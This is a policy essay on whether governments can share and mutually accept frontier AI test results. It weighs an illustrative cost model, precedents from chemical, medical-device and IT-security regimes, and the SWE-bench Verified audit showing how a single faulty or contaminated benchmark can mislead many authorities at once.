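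Two current efforts come fairly close to mutual acceptance of AI test results. In August 2025 the EU and the United States committed to negotiating a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity. *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026), from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, proposes that the two sides start by accepting each other's test results and assessors. That might cover the security of a product that contains AI, but hardly the abilities of the model inside it. Britain and Canada plan to develop interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices", according to the UK Cabinet Office. This wording concerns security practices, and neither government has promised to accept the other's test results.

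The EU shares evaluations most fully, among its own members. One Commission evaluation of a frontier model serves all 27 countries, and a high-risk system that has passed its assessment in Portugal will not need another in Poland. This works because EU members have the same statute and a common court to settle their disputes, both of which the Network's members lack.

Governments also have strategic reasons to keep testing models themselves. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute before release. It had dropped the request by October 2026, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). While the request stood, Britain could have lost its early tests of American models without any change in its own policy. If one country tested for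 everyone, it would have the same power over all its partners, and they would lack experienced staff if they had to resume testing.

In *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, Christoph (2026) adds that countries with industrial ambitions in AI may prefer their own assurance rules, even at a higher cost, because these build local expertise. For these countries, repeating a test is partly a way to train local experts.

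### The Paris call's repository

The public repository planned in the Paris call, with findings in a standard format, would be a modest form of data sharing. The copy of the call posted by the Dutch government suggests the repository could contain red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress test results. It also notes that the Network could help make methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions.

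A standard format matters because each developer defines its own risk tiers. Global News expects it to cut through the "cryptic warnings" that companies issue about their own models. If two companies report how many of the same challenges their models solved, in how many attempts and with which safeguards on, readers can at least compare the results.

In February, Christoph proposed that evaluation reports state at least the exact model version, the evaluator's credentials and access, the elicitation methods, the statistics, the hazards covered and the known limitations. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether a test met its requirements before ordering another. He warns that without a common structure, a developer could have to prepare a different package for each of five jurisdictions.

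A common report format is a good place to start because it doesn't require a common test. Two institutes can attack a model in different ways, which makes it more likely that one of them finds a weakness, and still describe their work under the same headings. This reduces paperwork for the developer while the public still benefits from two different tests.

The signatories have not yet settled who will run the repository, when it will open, what an entry must contain or who decides which findings are sensitive. If each developer decides for itself, the repository will tend to look too reassuring. Developers can safely publish a finding that a model can't help with nerve agents, but they would have to withhold a detailed finding that it can. A country that can only read the public entries might then see ten reassuring results and miss the one that shows a danger. To prevent this, developers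 could list every evaluation they ran and mark the ones whose results they withheld.

The call also does not require authorities to use what they read in the repository. It will reduce testing only if authorities trust an entry enough to cancel one of their own tests.

### A cost model with invented numbers

Whether sharing protocols saves money depends on how much the authorities' tests overlap and how much it costs them to check each other's work. The following model uses invented numbers.

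Suppose *n* authorities each want to test the same model, and each test costs *C*. Testing separately costs *nC* in total. Under a shared protocol, one authority runs its full test, including a common part that makes up a share *s* of the cost. Each of the other *n* − 1 authorities skips the common part, saving *sC*, but spends *v* on checking the first authority's work. Agreeing on the protocol costs *h*. The saving is therefore

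(*n* − 1)(*sC* − *v*) − *h*.

Take five authorities, a test cost of 100, a checking cost of 15 and a set-up cost of 80. Without sharing they spend 500.

| Common share of the test | Saved by each receiving authority, after checking | Total for four receiving authorities | Left after the set-up cost of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45 | 180 | 100 saved |
| 35% | 20 | 80 | Nothing |
| 30% | 15 | 60 | 20 lost |
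| 10% | −5 | −20 | 100 lost |

The protocol breaks even when 35% of the test is common. The five authorities save a fifth of their total spending if 60% is common, but they spend more than they would by testing separately if only 30% is.

Adding authorities can turn a net loss into a net saving. With a common share of 30%, seven authorities would save 10. With a share of 10%, adding authorities doesn't help, because each new one spends more on checking than it saves.

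Reusing the protocol helps too. In the 30% case, the authorities lose 20 on the first model but are 40 ahead after the second if they don't have to revise the protocol in between. Protocols are harder to reuse in AI than in most fields because a benchmark that separates good models from bad ones this year may be too easy next year. Some of the set-up work will therefore have to be repeated for every generation of models.

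The model also assumes that a receiving authority accepts every result that passes its check. If authorities instead reject one result in four and run the common part after all, the saving in the 60% case falls from 100 to 40, and it disappears if they reject about 42%. An agreement that lets authorities refuse a result for any reason may therefore save very little, but never letting them refuse would be dangerous.

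Developers and authorities may benefit unequally from a shared protocol. If the institutes pay for their own tests, it mainly saves taxpayers' money. It also saves the developer's engineers time, because five institutes testing separately need five sets of accounts, briefings and answers to technical questions. It does less to shorten the delay before release, since several institutes can test a model at once.

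### Chemicals: large savings, mostly from expensive tests

The best-known estimate of how much sharing can save comes from chemical safety. Under the Mutual Acceptance of Data system, countries agree on how to test a chemical and how laboratories should work. According to the OECD, if a laboratory in one participating country follows these rules, the other countries must accept its data. The system covers the OECD's 38 members and seven other countries: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand.

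According to the OECD, a country has to accept test data only if the product falls within the scope of the national programme that inspects laboratories. Experts from other countries examine each national programme every ten years. Acceptance therefore depends on regular checks of the inspectors as well as on the test method.

The countries share data but make their own decisions. Japan and Germany may accept the same study of how a pesticide affects fish, but Japan may ban the pesticide while Germany allows it.

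The OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* estimates that its chemicals programme saved governments and industry about 318 million euros a year, based mainly on data from 2016 to 2018. The programme cost about 8 million, leaving a net saving of roughly 310 million. An earlier estimate, from data for 2006 to 2008, was 177 million. More recently, the OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety* puts the yearly saving from mutual acceptance at around 410 million.

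These are estimates of what would have happened without the system, and they depend on one assumption in particular. About two thirds of the 318 million comes from pesticides. Companies introduced 11 new ones a year, the tests for each cost about 21.5 million euros, and each pesticide went on sale in an average of 3.5 world regions. The OECD assumed that without the system, each further region would refuse 35% of the data and require new tests. The saving is then

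11 × 21.5 million × 2.5 × 0.35 ≈ 207 million euros.

If regions would have refused only 20% of the data, the saving on pesticides would fall to about 118 million. The OECD based its percentages on surveys of the industries, which benefit from the system and have a reason to describe the alternative as expensive. But it considers the percentages conservative because countries would be unlikely to accept 65% of data produced by unfamiliar methods. Its cost estimate covers meetings, travel and the organisation's staff, but not what countries spend on inspecting laboratories. Even so, the inspections would have to cost a great deal to cancel out savings of this size.

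The breakdown of the savings is more useful for AI than the total because it shows that sharing saves the most where a single test is very expensive. Testing a new industrial chemical costs about 170,000 euros, less than a hundredth of the cost for a pesticide. Companies introduced about 30 times as many industrial chemicals as pesticides, but the saving on them was only about a fifth as large.

Foreign test results are also easier to reuse for chemicals than for AI models, because a pesticide molecule is the same in every country and will be the same in ten years. A developer can change a model's parameters, filters or instructions overnight, and the model may behave differently in Korean and in English. Before accepting a foreign test of a model, an authority would have to confirm that its citizens are using the version the evaluators tested.

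### Medical devices and IT security

Medical device regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share audits of manufacturers through the Medical Device Single Audit Program. A single audit by an approved auditing organisation can cover all five countries. The regulators began a pilot in 2014 and the full programme in 2017. Auditors check the manufacturer's quality management against the international standard ISO 13485 and the additional requirements of each country where it sells.

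Canada has gone furthest, requiring a certificate from the programme since 2019 for all but the lowest-risk devices. American officials accept the audit reports in place of most routine inspections but can still inspect a factory when they suspect a problem. Each country still decides for itself whether a device may be sold. There is no well-known estimate of the total savings, as there is for chemicals. A Canadian manufacturer that sells only in Canada saves nothing from an audit that satisfies several regulators.

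The programme depends on a common standard for quality management, which the regulators already had, and on their joint supervision of the auditing organisations. Its purpose is also limited, because an audit of a manufacturer doesn't show that its pacemakers work.

AI regulators could copy this arrangement sooner than the one for chemicals. One auditor could inspect a developer's records and security under the Illinois, California and EU rules, and write a short supplement for each set of rules. There would be fewer visits, and no authority would have to accept a foreign judgement about whether a model is dangerous.

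IT security is a more cautionary example. The Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A licensed laboratory tests each product, and a national body certifies it. About thirty countries have agreed to recognise one another's certificates. They periodically examine one another's certification bodies and can refuse a certificate for reasons of national security.

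In 2014 the members narrowed the range of certificates they had to accept. They had recognised certificates up to the fourth of seven levels of thoroughness, but after a transition period general recognition stopped at the second. Members still accept more demanding evaluations where international experts have agreed on detailed requirements for that type of product. They stopped recognising those that left more to each laboratory's judgement.

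This is discouraging for AI because the most important tests of frontier models leave a lot to judgement. An evaluator has to decide how hard to push a model, which tools to give it and when to stop. The IT security authorities stopped automatically relying on one another for similar decisions.

A Common Criteria certificate also covers one version of a product in a stated configuration. When the manufacturer fixes a security flaw, the new version differs from the one the laboratory tested. Frontier developers update their models and safeguards so often that such certificates would need a quick way to decide which changes require a new test.

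### What developers and institutes spend on AI tests

The cost model can't yet produce a real answer for AI because no developer is known to have published what it spends on tests for governments, or how much those tests overlap. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that standardised evaluations would lower the cost of operating across borders and help new companies enter the market. This is plausible, but the paper gives no figures to support it.

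In 2025, academic researchers working on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, ran 21,730 task attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. The attempts cost about $40,000 in total, or less than two dollars each, which gives some idea of the computing cost of automated testing.

Staff time can easily cost more than running the tests. Four evaluators working on a model for 20 business days, the period in Europe's Code of Practice, would cost 80,000 dollars at an assumed 1,000 dollars a day each. If one of them needed two weeks to check a foreign institute's automated results, the check would cost 10,000 dollars, which might be more than rerunning the benchmark with that institute's code.

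Institutes have little reason to agree to accept each other's results from cheap automated tests, because they can share the software and run it themselves. Such agreements are more useful for expensive tests, such as a study in which hundreds of volunteers try a laboratory task with and without a model's help, or weeks of attacks on a model by scarce specialists. Recruiting a second group of volunteers would cost about as much as recruiting the first.

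The Network's guide covers only cheap tests. The American draft on measuring how much a model helps people could become a common method for expensive tests if other countries adopt it.

### When one faulty test misleads everyone

Sharing also carries a risk. If five authorities rely on a single test, a fault in it affects all five decisions, rather than the one it would affect if each authority used a different test.

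Suppose each test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If two authorities use separate tests that fail independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If both use the same test, the chance remains 20%. Real tests often share some faults because evaluators read the same papers and use the same software, so the chance that two separate tests both miss the ability would lie between 4% and 20%.

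SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects, illustrates the problem. A model must repair code based on a description of a fault, and automated tests then check the repair. OpenAI published this version in August 2024 after human programmers had screened the tasks, and developers across the industry used it to advertise their models.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and concluded that it was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of them, the tests rejected correct solutions. Some tests required details of the fix that the problem description did not mention.

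That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that repaired every fault correctly, but in its own way, could fail all of them and score only 84%. If an authority worried about very capable programming agents had set its warning threshold at 90%, such a model might never have triggered it.

Running the benchmark again in ten countries would not have exposed this fault, because all ten institutes would have used the same tests and rejected the same correct answers. Their close agreement would have looked like confirmation. Somebody had to read the benchmark problems and the rejected solutions to find the fault.

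The choice of questions creates a similar error even when every question is sound. The 200 hacking problems in the earlier example gave a score of 10% with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. If the model always solves certain problems and always fails the others, all of that uncertainty comes from which 200 problems the evaluators chose. Five institutes that run the same 200 problems will all get 10% and learn nothing more about the model's wider ability. If each uses 200 different problems of the same kind, they will have 1,000 between them, and the standard error will fall to about 0.95 percentage points.

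OpenAI's auditors also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. This is called contamination, and it is hard to avoid with public material because the original repairs are on the internet, where developers collect training data.

Contamination made the faulty tests more misleading. A model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce details missing from the description, and so pass a test that rejects a valid solution based only on the description. A government comparing two models might therefore have concluded that the one with more contaminated training data was better at programming.

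The audit doesn't show how common faulty tests are in the other 362 problems, because the auditors deliberately chose problems that models often failed. Tests that accept wrong solutions would more likely be in the problems that models usually passed. OpenAI also competes on this benchmark and may have had its own reasons for retiring it. But Epoch AI, an independent research group, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

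### Private questions, new questions and a common core

Evaluators can reduce contamination by keeping test questions private. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends withholding the questions, the answers or both. It also notes that a model trained only on a benchmark's format may score higher than it would on unfamiliar material, so keeping questions private protects only partly if their format is well known.

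Test questions become harder to keep secret as more institutes take part. If, for illustration, each of five institutes had a 3% chance of leaking the questions in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.97^5, or about 14%. With ten institutes, it would be about 26%. The developer may also receive the questions during testing, because evaluators usually send them to a closed model running on the developer's computers. The institutes would need a contract that forbids the developer to keep or study the questions, and some way to check that it complies.

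Keeping test questions private doesn't prevent faulty grading and can make it last longer. Anyone could download the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so outsiders could inspect them. If five governments had kept such a benchmark secret, fewer people could have found its mistakes. At least one institute that did not write the questions should therefore read them and try to solve a sample.

Regularly replacing some of the questions limits the damage from a leak. If evaluators replace a third of them each year, a leaked question remains in use for three years at most. They should keep some questions long enough to link the old and new versions, or nobody will know whether a higher score reflects a better model or an easier test.

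In the invented example, suppose the authorities pay 80 to set up the protocol and another 50 to renew it with new questions for each later model. With a common share of 60%, they save 130 on each later model. With a share of 30%, they save only 10, and they would save nothing if renewal cost 60.

The remaining option is for all authorities to share one set of tests for dangers that are much the same everywhere, such as help with biological weapons or attacks on widely used software, and for each to add tests for its own languages, laws and public services. The five-step roadmap recommends a similar balance between standardisation and customisation. The medical device regulators already combine a common audit with national requirements.

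A common core still exposes every member to the same faults. The authorities could reduce this risk by agreeing on the kind, difficulty and grading of the questions while each draws its own sample from a large pool. A receiving authority could also rerun a tenth of the common core with new questions and include the expense in its checking cost. If the common core costs 60, as in the more favourable example, the rerun would cost about 6. The authority would still save most of the money and would have some evidence of its own if the original test turned out to be wrong.
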